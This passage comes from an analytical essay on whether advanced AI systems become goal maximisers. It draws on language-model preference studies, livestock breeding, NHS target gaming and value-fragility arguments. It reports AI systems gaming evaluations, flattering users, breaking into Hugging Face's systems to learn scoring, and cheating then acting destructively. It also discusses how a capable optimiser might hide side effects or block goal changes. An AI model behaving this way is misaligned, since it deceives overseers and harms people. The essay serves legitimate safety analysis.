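| Utility of a gamble | Came closer to the average utility of its possible results |
| Choosing the highest-utility option in open-ended questions | Rose to over 60% |
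| Similarity between different models' utilities | Rose |
| Preference for outcomes that give an AI coercive power | Fell |
| Willingness to have strong preferences reversed in future | Fell |
| Discounting of delayed money | Came closer to a hyperbolic curve |

Random answers would produce a circle in 25% of triples, so a rate below 1% is impressive. The trend in models' choices between gambles also matters, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about such choices. If more capable models had given more chaotic answers, the third step would have looked much weaker.

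But an orderly ranking doesn't show that a model has a goal. Most people agree that curing a disease is better than receiving a parrot, and a model trained on human writing could reproduce that order without trying to bring anything about. The open-ended test included questions such as which painting the model would save from a fire. Agreement between those answers and the forced choices shows that the model gives the same opinion in two formats. Mazeika and colleagues go further and read the agreement as a sign that models increasingly use their utilities to make decisions.

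The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with a single fixed utility function. Someone who discounts hyperbolically might choose $1,000 today over $1,200 next month, but $1,200 in 13 months over $1,000 in 12. A year later, if nothing else has changed, this person will want to reverse the second choice. Economists consider such reversals a standard example of inconsistency over time, and a trader could profit from them. The experiment didn't ask models to choose again after a delay, so it doesn't show whether they would reverse their choices.

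The most widely discussed result concerned the relative value of lives. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. To get these figures, they fitted a curve for each kind of good X in quantity N:

utility = a ln N + b

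This curve often fitted very well. Because it is logarithmic, a system that actually maximised the sum of such curves would give every good some of its resources, as in the earlier budget example. Measured this way, even these troubling preferences don't lead to a corner solution among the goods they include.

### Changing the question

The values that forced choices reveal depend partly on the answer options. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of nationalities with GPT-4o on two rating scales. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but it consistently valued lives equally on a five-point scale that included one. A slight preference, or a habit of breaking ties the same way, could therefore have produced much of the hierarchy.

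Each format shows how the model answers in that format, but the neutral answer isn't obviously the model's true preference either. Developers train chatbots to avoid ranking people by nationality, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

Wording can matter as well. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) compared models' moral preferences across many phrasings and found inconsistencies that a test with one phrasing would miss. But a larger experiment, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), suggests that ordinary paraphrasing matters less than the task the model is doing. It put the same choices to five models, both as a bare question and while the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason briefly before choosing.

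In one part of the study, models compared 15 countries on traits such as culture and democracy. For one model, Llama-3.3-70B, changing the setting had a statistically significant effect in 22 of 60 tests, compared with 3 of 30 for paraphrasing and 8 of 150 for changing the randomness of the model's answers.

The other part used 50 outcomes and the same kind of utility model as *Utility Engineering*. The broad order barely changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order, but 61% of outcomes moved significantly between at least one pair of settings. Exchange rates were less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five exchange rates was 2.47 times the smallest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given region for six of seven world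 regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

The figure of 2.47 probably overstates the real change somewhat. It compares the highest and lowest of five estimates, which would differ a little by chance, and an exchange rate becomes very sensitive when one outcome has a utility close to zero. It's also possible that a model writing a school essay is predicting what such an essay would argue, and that its own preferences, if it has any, stay the same. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish these explanations.

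The distinction matters less for the third step than it might seem. If the setting changes what a model chooses, a utility function measured in one setting doesn't predict its choices in another. One could still write a larger function that takes the setting as an input, but it would describe a system that pursues different goals in different jobs. That gives no reason to expect all the system's work to push the world in one direction.

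### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models make an effort to bring about outcomes they prefer, as people usually do. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. They told the model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of some nationality from a terminal illness.

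Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in the outcome, which came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models, which did not see the outcomes, judged which piece of writing was better. Zhou and Ackerman also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the method could detect a difference in effort.

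| Prompt A | Prompt B | Share of comparisons won by A |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks highly | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Explicit plea for a strong effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) | "You are a skilled essayist" (or translator, etc.) | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% in the first row is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better, since a plea for effort improved their work, but an outcome they had ranked highly did not improve it. Larger differences in utility didn't help. Zhou and Ackerman also let the models reason before writing the essays, and that didn't help either.

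The models may not have believed in the sponsor. But a thorough maximiser of outcomes shouldn't need much belief, because if extra effort has no downside, even a small chance of saving 1,000 lives justifies it. However, the models wrote worse when the stated outcome was harmful, so they do sometimes respond to what a prompt says will happen. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, so the worse writing may be a mild form of refusal.

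The seven models didn't include the most capable ones available, and writing quality is only one kind of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred preferences from the actions models chose when the results were uncertain. These inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. A utility function may therefore summarise a model's behaviour well in one kind of task, even if it differs from the one the model reports and doesn't carry over to other tasks.

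### What happened in use

Laboratory questions about parrots and sponsors are very different from the work people now give AI systems. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes that each looked helpful on its own. OpenAI thought that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Trials with a small group of users had gone well, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

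This is a plausible case of over-optimisation outside the laboratory, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much the ratings contributed. The case is weak evidence that GPT-4o had a goal of its own. Training made flattering answers more likely, and the model could have given them without any plan to collect approval. The goal wasn't fixed either, since OpenAI changed it after noticing the problem.

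Newer systems work on long tasks and can look for ways to score well, so their behaviour is more informative. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't regard either figure as robust. Still, a 24-fold gap implies that the model passed many of the longer tasks without doing the work as intended.

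In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Such behaviour has two possible explanations. The systems may be pursuing a high score within each task, because training rewarded high scores and sometimes rewarded cheating. Or they may have a lasting goal about the world that a high score would help them achieve. For example, a system that wanted to gain influence over the next decade might cheat on a test to look capable.

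I think the evidence favours the first reading. We would expect training on imperfect scores to produce cheating that raises the score on the task at hand, so we don't need a further goal to explain it. A system with a lasting goal would sometimes accept a lower score to advance it, would pursue the same aim in unrelated tasks, and would try to keep developers from changing it. The experiments with offered outcomes tested for something like the first of these signs, extra effort for the sake of a preferred world, and didn't find it. But a system with a long-term plan and good judgement might hide all three signs, so their absence is less reassuring in systems that can recognise a test.

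If the first reading is right and systems chase a score on each task, they could still do serious and even permanent damage. A system with a small task can take large actions to complete it, like the cauldron agent that floods a room to be sure of its score. But these actions would have no common direction, because the system's reason for them ends with the task, and the next task may call for something quite different. The damage would look more like a series of accidents than the conversion of the universe into one product.

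### Amodei's objection to the single-goal picture

Dario Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, argues more broadly against expecting a maximiser. He runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, so he knows such systems well and has a commercial interest in how people see them.

Amodei objects to the usual argument for pessimism. According to that argument, developers train a model on many kinds of task, and gaining power helps with most of them, so the model learns to seek power in general and eventually seeks it at humanity's expense. He calls this a vague argument about incentives that people mistake for proof. It assumes that a model focuses on a single, narrow goal and works out everything else as a means to it. Anthropic's research suggests that models instead pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations and characters, which he calls personas, from the human writing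 they first learn from. Later training mostly selects among these personas. It can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to derive its methods from the goal alone.

One of his examples bears on whether reward becomes the goal. Anthropic trained Claude in environments where cheating was possible and told it not to cheat. Claude cheated anyway, then began behaving destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. When the instructions instead invited it to cheat, to help the researchers understand the environments, the wider bad behaviour went away. If training simply installed reward as a fixed goal, changing the instructions shouldn't have made such a difference, because the opportunities for reward were the same.

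Amodei expects some of the strange behaviours that training produces to be coherent, persistent and destructive. A model might act out science fiction from its training data, or conclude that humanity deserves to die because people eat animals. He also accepts that more capable models are more coherent over long tasks. He thinks disaster is possible but not the default outcome, and that it could happen without an AI maximising anything.

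Defenders of the single-goal picture reply that the number of goals hardly matters. They used one goal because it is easier to explain, and a superintelligence with a hundred goals would still devote nearly everything to whichever one kept benefiting from more resources. The mathematics partly supports them. Suppose a system with a budget of 1,000,000 maximises

ln x + 100(1 − e^−y)

where x and y cost 1 each. The value of y can never exceed 100, while the value of x keeps growing. The system spends about 18 on y and everything else on x. So the world does end up almost entirely devoted to x. But those 18 units provide practically all the value that y could ever have. If y were human welfare, a tiny share of the resources would be enough to secure it. Several goals can therefore still produce an extreme state, but whether people lose what they care about depends on whether it is among those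 goals and in what form.

The other main reply is that today's systems are too weak to test the theory. Power helps with almost any goal because of how the world works, so this applies even to systems that aren't single-minded. On this view, a system falls back on personas when it can't work out the best action, and they will matter less as it gets better at doing so. Even if one developer builds a powerful system that doesn't behave this way, another could build a stronger one that does.

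This reply is right that we can't settle what a superintelligence would do by looking at how a chatbot behaves. But it doesn't follow that a system will do something because it would work. A programming system might understand that taking over a data centre would make it slightly more likely to finish its code, and still not consider doing so, because training shaped it to write code rather than to maximise the probability that the code exists. People often agree that an argument is sound and don't act on it. Developers also have commercial reasons to want systems that stay within limits, since a customer who asks for a program doesn't want the system to take over a data centre to finish it. Those reasons would weaken if companies believed they were in a race, or increasingly wanted systems to run whole projects with little supervision.

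If current systems are too weak to be evidence against the single-goal picture, they can't be evidence for it either. Trends across models could still be informative, but so far they conflict. *Utility Engineering* found that more capable models gave more consistent answers and were less willing to have their preferences reversed, as we would expect if models were slowly becoming maximisers. In Trhlik and colleagues' study, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to its setting, with 33% of its utility rankings differing significantly between settings, while Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, was the least sensitive, with 12%. We might have expected the reverse if varied personas were a weakness that models outgrow. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and a stronger model may just be better at noticing what each setting calls for. But that would still be skill at adapting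 to the task, which training rewards and a single fixed goal doesn't require.

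## What selective breeding, targets and companies show

People were optimising hard for one or a few measures long before chatbots existed. Plant breeders have selected for a single trait for more than a century, and governments have tied managers' jobs to a few numerical targets. These optimisers are far weaker than the one in the argument, but they worked on living things and real institutions for long enough to affect what the measures left out.

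### A century of selecting maize

In 1896, researchers in Illinois began selecting maize for the oil and protein content of its kernels. From one starting population, they bred separate lines for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. The figures below, from *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*, cover 100 generations, one per year.

| Selected for | Content at the start | Content after 100 generations |
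|---|---|---|
| High oil | 4–6% | 20% |
| Low oil | 4–6% | 1% |
| High protein | 8–12% | 32% |
| Low protein | 8–12% | 4% |

Few optimisers have had such a fixed goal for so long, and the lines ended up far outside the original range. The low lines eventually stopped falling. According to *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding*, selection against oil stopped working because of the limits of measurement, since breeders can't pick the lower of two plants if both read close to zero. Selection against protein stopped working for physiological reasons, presumably because a seed with any less wouldn't grow. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* reports that the high lines were still responding after 100 generations.

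Genetics helps to explain how such ordinary selection got so far. According to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, at least 50 places in the genome contribute to the difference in oil content between the high and low lines, and none accounts for more than 2% of it. Suppose for simplicity that there are exactly 50, that every plant has two copies of each, and that half the copies in the original population raise oil content. The chance that all 100 of a random plant's copies do so is then 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰.

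Nobody could find that plant by searching the original population. But a breeder who keeps the best fifth of the ears each year, applying only 2.3 bits of selection a year, can move a long way towards it over a century, because crossing the survivors creates combinations that didn't exist before. Repeated mild selection can therefore reach states that a single round of very strong selection from a fixed set of options can't.

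These states weren't permanent. When the researchers reversed selection at generation 48 in lines bred for low oil and low protein, the lines responded quickly. The extreme kernels also did no harm, since the experiment didn't determine what anyone else grew. Commercial breeders have to satisfy farmers on many traits at once, and their results look less dramatic. Maize yields in the United States rose by about 1% with each later year of a variety's introduction over the 70 years from 1930.

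### Chickens that grow four times as fast

Breeders of broilers, chickens raised for meat, also selected hard on a few traits. Early on, they had limited statistical tools, so they concentrated on traits that were valuable, easy to measure and strongly inherited, such as body weight. University of Alberta researchers later raised three lines of broiler side by side on the same feed. Two had gone without selective breeding since 1957 and 1978 respectively, and the third was a commercial line from 2005.

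| Line | Average weight at 56 days | Feed per kilogram of weight gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 905 g | 2.85 kg |
| 1978 | 1,808 g | 2.14 kg |
| 2005 | 4,202 g | 1.92 kg |

These weights imply growth of 3.4% a year from 1957 to 1978 and 3.2% a year from then until 2005, so progress had barely slowed after half a century. The 1957 birds spilled a lot of feed, so part of the improvement in the last column comes from less spillage. The birds' proportions changed too. *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* reports that the main breast muscle makes up about 9% of body mass at five weeks in a line unselected since the 1950s and nearly 18% in a modern one.

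*Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* describes how the birds' muscles, which use oxygen, outgrew the heart and lungs that supply it. This may leave birds prone to ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. But according to another review, *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, fast growth doesn't inevitably cause the circulation to fail.

The parents of these birds carry the same genes for growth, but growth and reproduction conflict, so farmers limit how much the parents eat. Partly as a result, their body fat has fallen by about half in 30 years, according to *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition*.

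### What breeders left out

Rauw and colleagues (1998) reviewed the side effects of selection in farm animals and found that animals bred for high production efficiency seem to be at greater risk of behavioural, physiological and immunological problems. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* repeats this conclusion and cites a later meta-analysis, which found that selecting poultry for faster growth had a large negative effect on immune function. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) reports that past breeding goals for livestock centred on growth and neglected fertility, health and welfare, and that farmers now cull many animals early because of lameness, infected udders or poor fertility.

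The side effects were mixed. According to *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production*, selection for body weight made some poultry less aggressive. Pigs bred for lean growth became more fearful and more prone to a stress syndrome, and the product itself was damaged, as some of their meat turned pale and soft.

Dairy cows show why a trait left out of the breeding target tends to suffer. A cow that gives a great deal of milk can run short of energy just when an embryo needs to implant. According to *Research in Reproduction*, about 60% of pregnancy attempts fail, though milk yield is probably not the only cause. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, fertility loses resources to the trait being selected, but it hasn't fallen to zero. Cows produce milk only after calving, so selection for milk also protects fertility up to a point.

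Breeders can protect it further with a selection index, which ranks animals by a weighted sum of several traits. Suppose the genetic correlation between milk yield and fertility is −0.3. Selecting for milk alone then lowers fertility by 0.3 standard deviations for every standard deviation that it adds to milk. If breeders instead rank cows by

milk + 0.3 × fertility

with both traits in standard deviations, fertility stays constant and milk still improves 95% as fast. In general, if the correlation is r, holding the second trait constant leaves √(1 − r²) of the original rate of progress. A correlation of −0.8 would leave only 60%.

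These figures assume that breeders know the genetic merit of every cow exactly. Fertility is harder to measure than milk, so protecting it means giving up more milk in practice. Still, the calculation agrees with the budget examples, in which leaving something out did far more damage than giving it a slightly wrong weight.

Selecting broilers for growth inadvertently made them fatter, but breeders have since partly reversed this through more refined selection, as *Fighting Fat With Fat* reports. In the Alberta experiment, the 1978 birds had more abdominal fat for their size than the 1957 birds, and the 2005 birds were in between. Fat wastes feed, the largest cost in raising a chicken, so producers had a financial reason to reduce it. Low fertility in dairy cows has been harder to correct. *Research in Reproduction* found little improvement over the previous decade despite a lot of research,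 and recommended giving more weight to other traits in breeding.

Producers have less reason to correct a harm that falls only on the bird. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* compares a modern broiler, which reaches a slaughter weight of 2.2 kg in 34 or 35 days, with a slower-growing bird bred for better welfare. The slower bird would take 56 days and need 27% more feed energy. Feed is about two-thirds of the cost of producing chicken, so the extra feed alone would raise that cost by roughly 18%.

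Breeding even faster-growing birds would gain producers little by comparison. At the apparent biological limit, a broiler would reach slaughter weight only 1.2 days sooner and need 8% less feed energy. Livestock in general don't yet seem to be constrained by such limits. *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection?* treats the apparent absence of limits to productivity as a puzzle, because energy spent on output can't be used for anything else.

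### Waiting times in English hospitals

Unlike maize, managers who work to a target can manipulate the measure. From 2001, the British government published a rating of zero to three stars for each of the trusts that run hospitals, ambulances and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS). A trust that missed a few key targets could get zero stars, and its chief executive could lose their job. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, compared reported performance before and after the ratings began.

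| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who spent over four hours in accident and emergency | 23% (2002) | 5.3% (April–June 2004) |
| Ambulance trusts, out of 17, that reached more than 75% of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | 1 (year to March 2000) | 14 (year to March 2005) |
| Patients waiting over 12 months for a planned admission | 67,000 (March 1998) | 24 (March 2005) |
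| Patients waiting over 9 months for a planned admission | 185,000 (March 1998) | 41 (March 2005) |

The ambulance figures are the most informative because the measure stayed the same while the pressure to score well on it increased, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. England had asked ambulances to reach 75% of these calls within 8 minutes since 1996, but reported performance jumped only when the target began to count towards a trust's star rating. Wales adopted the same target without star ratings, and its ambulances stayed at about 50% from 2001 to 2004.

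Hospital waits diverged in a similar way. In March 2003, almost nobody on the waiting list in England had waited more than 12 months for a planned admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Waits in Wales and Northern Ireland then also fell sharply. Bevan and Hood suspect that England's ratings put pressure on its neighbours.

Some of the improvement was not real. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, collected evidence of gaming from official inquiries, inspections and surveys:

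- A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" some response times to bring them under 8 minutes. In the records this shows up as a spike at 8 minutes, with few responses just above it.
- Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others drafted in extra staff or cancelled operations during the period when officials measured performance.
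- Patients were supposed to get a bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission, so one response was to put trolleys in hallways and call them beds.
- Nine trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, which affected nearly 6,000 patient records.

The worst harm occurred in Bristol, where eye services met the target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients are estimated to have lost their vision over two years.

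Patient surveys give a rough idea of how much of the improvement in emergency departments was genuine. In 2004/05, the official share of patients seen within four hours was 96%, but only 77% of surveyed patients reported being seen that quickly. The official statistics therefore overstated performance, but the survey figure had still risen from 69% two years earlier. Auditors who checked data at 55 trusts likewise concluded that errors did not undermine the overall national trends.

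The targets led to extremes only where the rules demanded them. A maximum waiting time allowed no exceptions, and the number of people waiting longer fell almost to zero. Ambulance trusts had to reach only 75% of calls in time, and they tended to meet that figure without going much beyond it. Unlike the cauldron agent, managers have a reason to hold back if they expect a better result this year to raise next year's target. The economist Alec Nove had noticed the same restraint in Soviet industry, where a wise director would fulfil 105% of the plan but never 125%.

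The government kept changing the rules. It cut the maximum wait for a planned admission from 18 months in 2001 to 9 months in 2004, and raised the four-hour target from 90% to 98% of patients. Family doctors had to offer an appointment within two working days, and during the 2005 election campaign a voter complained to Tony Blair on television that they were refusing to book any further ahead. In one survey, 30% of patients reported this problem. The last star ratings appeared in July 2005, although the government kept many of the targets.

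Bevan and Hood wanted to reform targets rather than abolish them. They proposed an independent body to check the data and less predictable assessment. Drivers, for example, don't know whether a particular speed camera is switched on. But official inspectors were starting to rely more on statistics and self-assessment and less on visits, which had uncovered much of the gaming. Bevan and Hood also noted that a government that wants to announce good results has little incentive to look for false ones.

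Later judgements of the NHS targets differ. Bevan (2009), in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, argued that they had brought real improvements in care. His own university, LSE, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins as having no doubt that the policy worked and that waits fell. But a report by the health data company Dr Foster, as described in the trade magazine National Health Executive, warned that an obsession with targets encouraged staff to neglect whatever nobody measured. Both views can be true, because waits can fall while care gets worse in unmeasured areas. One study of adult intensive care found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its treatment.

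### Would the argument condemn companies too?

A large company can do things that no individual can, and its goal, profit, leaves out much of what people care about. Katja Grace (2022) uses this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* to challenge the argument for an AI catastrophe. As she outlines it, superhuman AI systems would probably be goal-directed, partly because such behaviour is economically valuable, and their goals would probably be bad for people, so the future would probably be bad too. Grace objects that similar reasoning would lead us to expect corporations to destroy the world. Corporations do cause serious harm, but few people think they make human extinction likely.

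Defenders of the argument reply that a company has no clear way to become more powerful than everyone else combined. It employs a small fraction of humanity, and its staff have their own aims, are hard to coordinate, and can resign or report a crime. Laws restrict what the company may do, and rivals compete for its customers. An AI system that could copy itself might avoid most of these limits.

This reply answers the comparison, but it also implies that superhuman ability and an incomplete goal are not enough for catastrophe. The argument therefore has to show that AI systems would escape the limits that restrain companies. Whether they would depends partly on whether those limits get stronger as AI does. The Spanish could begin their conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers because they had far better weapons. A modern soldier is much better armed than they were but can't take a modern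 city alone, because its defenders have modern weapons too. If people can use AI systems to keep other AI systems in check, the modern case is the better guide. It would be a poor guide if AI systems cooperated against people, or if one of them improved too quickly for the rest to respond.

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, argues that companies are the wrong comparison. Because the governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company, it argues that we should expect the largest risks from human organisations to come from governments. Governments have fought world wars and built nuclear arsenals, so their record is less reassuring than that of companies. But no government has controlled the whole world, and none has pursued one unchanging goal for centuries.

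### Children and chickens

Around 1800, roughly four in ten children died before age five. Today fewer than one in twenty do, and in rich countries well under one in a hundred. This is an extreme state by historical standards, and almost everyone would call it a great improvement. Vaccines, clean water, better food and rising incomes all contributed, usually because people wanted several things besides fewer deaths, and no single optimiser was responsible. Recorded child deaths are also unusually close to what people care about, since it's hard to reduce them for long without keeping children alive.

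Over part of the same period, farmers and breeders made meat much cheaper. In the United States, poultry prices rose half as fast as other prices between 1960 and 2004, and chicken consumption per person rose from 9.4 kg in 1950 to 39.2 kg in 2005. Farmers and breeders aimed for cheap output, and animal welfare mattered mainly when it affected production. *Genotype by environment interaction and breeding for robustness in livestock* describes factory farming as involving overcrowding, restricted movement, unnatural diets and surgery without anaesthetic.

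People now slaughter tens of billions of chickens a year, so anyone who gives the birds' suffering substantial weight may think it outweighs a good deal of human progress. Someone who gives it little weight will see mostly cheaper food. Both are judging the same state of the world and differ only in how they value it.

The two trends also differ in who could object. Parents who wanted their children to live could demand clean water, and NHS patients could complain to a prime minister on television, but broilers can't complain. Producers reduced body fat because it cost them money, but the parent birds' hunger costs them nothing directly. Public concern about factory farming grew in the 1960s, after the book *Animal Machines* came out, yet the broilers of 2005 were more than twice as heavy at 56 days as those of 1978.

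So the ability to revise a goal limits extremes only if the people who can revise it notice the harm and care about it. In the maize experiment, the researchers could have changed direction at any time, but an extreme was their aim. In the NHS, the government could change the targets, but it relied on data from the managers it was judging. When people noticed a harm and had a reason to act, as with body fat in broilers, the side effect shrank and they didn't have to give up the main goal.

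### What a stronger optimiser would change

All of these optimisers were slow. A maize breeder gets one generation a year, and the NHS published its ratings annually, so people had time to find problems and respond. A system that could transform an industry in weeks might do most of its damage before anyone had measured it.

They also had little power over the people in charge of the goal. Chickens can't stop breeders from changing the selection index. Some NHS managers falsified records, but they couldn't prevent an election or dismiss the health minister. A much more capable optimiser might be able to hide its side effects or prevent anyone from changing its goal.

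The optimiser would also have more options. If it could produce meat without chickens or milk without cows, it would no longer depend on the health of either animal, just as a widget factory that can cool its machines without clean river water no longer needs the river to be clean. This independence might even benefit the animals, although it would not benefit the river.

Greater ability could also help. Better statistics let breeders select for several traits at once, and a more capable system might predict side effects that people would miss, which would help if somebody had asked it to avoid them. The historical record is biased towards problems that people survived, because nobody would be left to record an optimiser that had ended civilisation.

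## How good or bad a world optimised for the wrong thing would be

The second step of the argument claims that if a system optimised everything within its reach, the resulting world would be extremely good or extremely bad by true utility. Such optimisation would be much broader than chicken breeding, which transformed the chicken but left most of the world as it was. Most writers who defend the claim concentrate on the bad outcome.

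### Losing one value at a time

*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) argues for the fragility of value, the thesis that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless goals inherited in detail from human values shape it. Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of strange, non-human beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand, but without that inheritance he expects something dull and pointless, such as a universe tiled with paperclips.

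Yudkowsky's examples are minds that have nearly all of our values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind cares about having the right feelings but not about contact with reality. It feels that it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, though none of this has happened. A third places no value on conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries but nobody consciously enjoys them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this last case is possible.

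An intelligent system would not necessarily value novelty, because trying new things is useful only up to a point. Suppose a system has a million days to fill and 1,000 kinds of experience to choose from. It can try each for a day and repeat the best one for the other 999,000 days. People would get bored long before the end, because evolution turned a useful habit of exploring into something we want for its own sake.

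The system would also get no sign that something had gone wrong. If it replayed one experience forever, it would be doing very well by its own standard. *An even deeper atheism*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, quotes Yudkowsky's explanation. Experience tends to correct false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it can't show that a utility function is wrong, because a utility function makes no predictions.

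Yudkowsky's claim is narrower than his title suggests. He says that some omissions would each destroy all value, but not that every omission would.

### From a few omissions to any small error

Readers often draw a broader lesson, that extreme optimisation of any slightly wrong utility function leads to a worthless world. Yudkowsky has sometimes encouraged this reading. Carlsmith quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky imagines an exact, 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and says that the value an AI creates from it falls off rapidly as the description mutates. Nate Soares of MIRI made a related claim about training in a 2025 interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said that a weak system's slight deviations from what people want can become very large when the system is more capable.

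Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning behind the broader lesson as follows. True utility and a slightly wrong version of it are correlated within the familiar range of options, but not across the far larger space that extreme optimisation searches. The option that scores highest on the wrong version is therefore no better, on average, than one picked at random from that space. A random arrangement of the matter and energy in the reachable universe is worthless, so we should expect the optimised universe to be worthless too.

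Carlsmith says this argument is not conclusive, and that someone would need to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. The statistical results give part of the explanation. Independent heavy-tailed errors produce this breakdown, while independent bell-curve errors let true utility keep rising.

The last part of the reconstruction also depends on which options the system searches. A random choice from all the arrangements of atoms that physics allows is probably lifeless, while a random way of organising a human society still produces a society, though perhaps a bad one. On this argument, we should therefore expect a worthless world only from a system that can consider, and build, nearly anything.

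### How close is close enough

Some errors are harmless however hard a system optimises. Let U be true utility and V the system's utility function, and suppose that they never differ by more than e in any possible world. Let a be the world with the highest V and b the world with the highest U. Then

U(a) ≥ V(a) − e ≥ V(b) − e ≥ U(b) − 2e

The first and last inequalities hold because the two functions differ by at most e, and the middle one holds because no world has a higher V than a. Maximising V therefore loses at most 2e of true utility. If utility runs from 0 to 100 and the error is at most 1, the loss is at most 2, whether the system compares ten worlds or 10¹⁰⁰.

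A larger universe doesn't change this by itself. If U is positive and V is always within 1% of it, then by the same reasoning the system achieves at least 0.99/1.01, or about 98%, of the best possible true utility, however large that is.

The bound must hold in every possible world, but people can check only familiar ones. Suppose that x milligrams of a medicine have a true benefit of x − x²/200, but a system counts the benefit as x. For doses up to 2 mg, the two differ by at most 0.02, and a system limited to those doses makes the right choice. If it can give up to 1,000 mg, it gives 1,000, for a true benefit of −4,000. The best dose was 100 mg, with a benefit of 50. A small error in testing is therefore reassuring only if there is reason to think the error stays small elsewhere. A single large error can be enough to cause a bad outcome, as with the one misjudged setting at the railway junction.

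The bound measures closeness by how differently two functions rate worlds, whereas Yudkowsky's 1,000-byte example measures it by how much of the text has changed. These measures can give very different answers. Adding a minus sign to a program changes one character but reverses its ranking of worlds, and two programs with hardly a line in common can rank all worlds identically.

A second calculation covers the case where the system's utility function leaves out something that matters. Suppose a system divides 100 units of resources between x and y, and true utility is √(xy). An even split is best and gives a true utility of 50. A system that maximises x alone puts all 100 units into x, which gives a true utility of √(100 × 0) = 0. Each quantity is worthless without the other, much as discoveries are worthless in Yudkowsky's example if nobody is conscious.

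But suppose true utility is (x + y)/2 instead. The system chooses the same extreme state, with 100 units of x and no y, and true utility is 50, the highest possible. The same state can therefore be a ruined world or the best possible one, depending on whether the things people value can replace one another.

As in the earlier budget example, getting the weights wrong does less harm than leaving something out, but the harm grows quickly as one weight nears zero. In the next table, the system includes both quantities but gives x more than its proper weight of 50%. (It maximises x to the power w times y to the power 1 − w, where w is the weight on x, and so spends that share of its resources on x.)

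| Weight on x | Split of 100 (x, y) | True utility, √(xy) | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50, 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 67% | 67, 33 | 47 | 94% |
| 90% | 90, 10 | 30 | 60% |
| 99% | 99, 1 | 9.9 | 20% |
| 100% | 100, 0 | 0 | 0% |

### Faces without noses

Grace's objection to the fragility argument depends on this difference. She argues Yudkowsky's examples show that value is lost when one of its components is set to zero, which implies little about smaller errors. Human faces would be fragile by the same reasoning, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but an image generator trained on photographs almost never does. Someone writing down human values from memory might likewise forget boredom, and Grace suspects that writing them down was closer to the plan in 2009.

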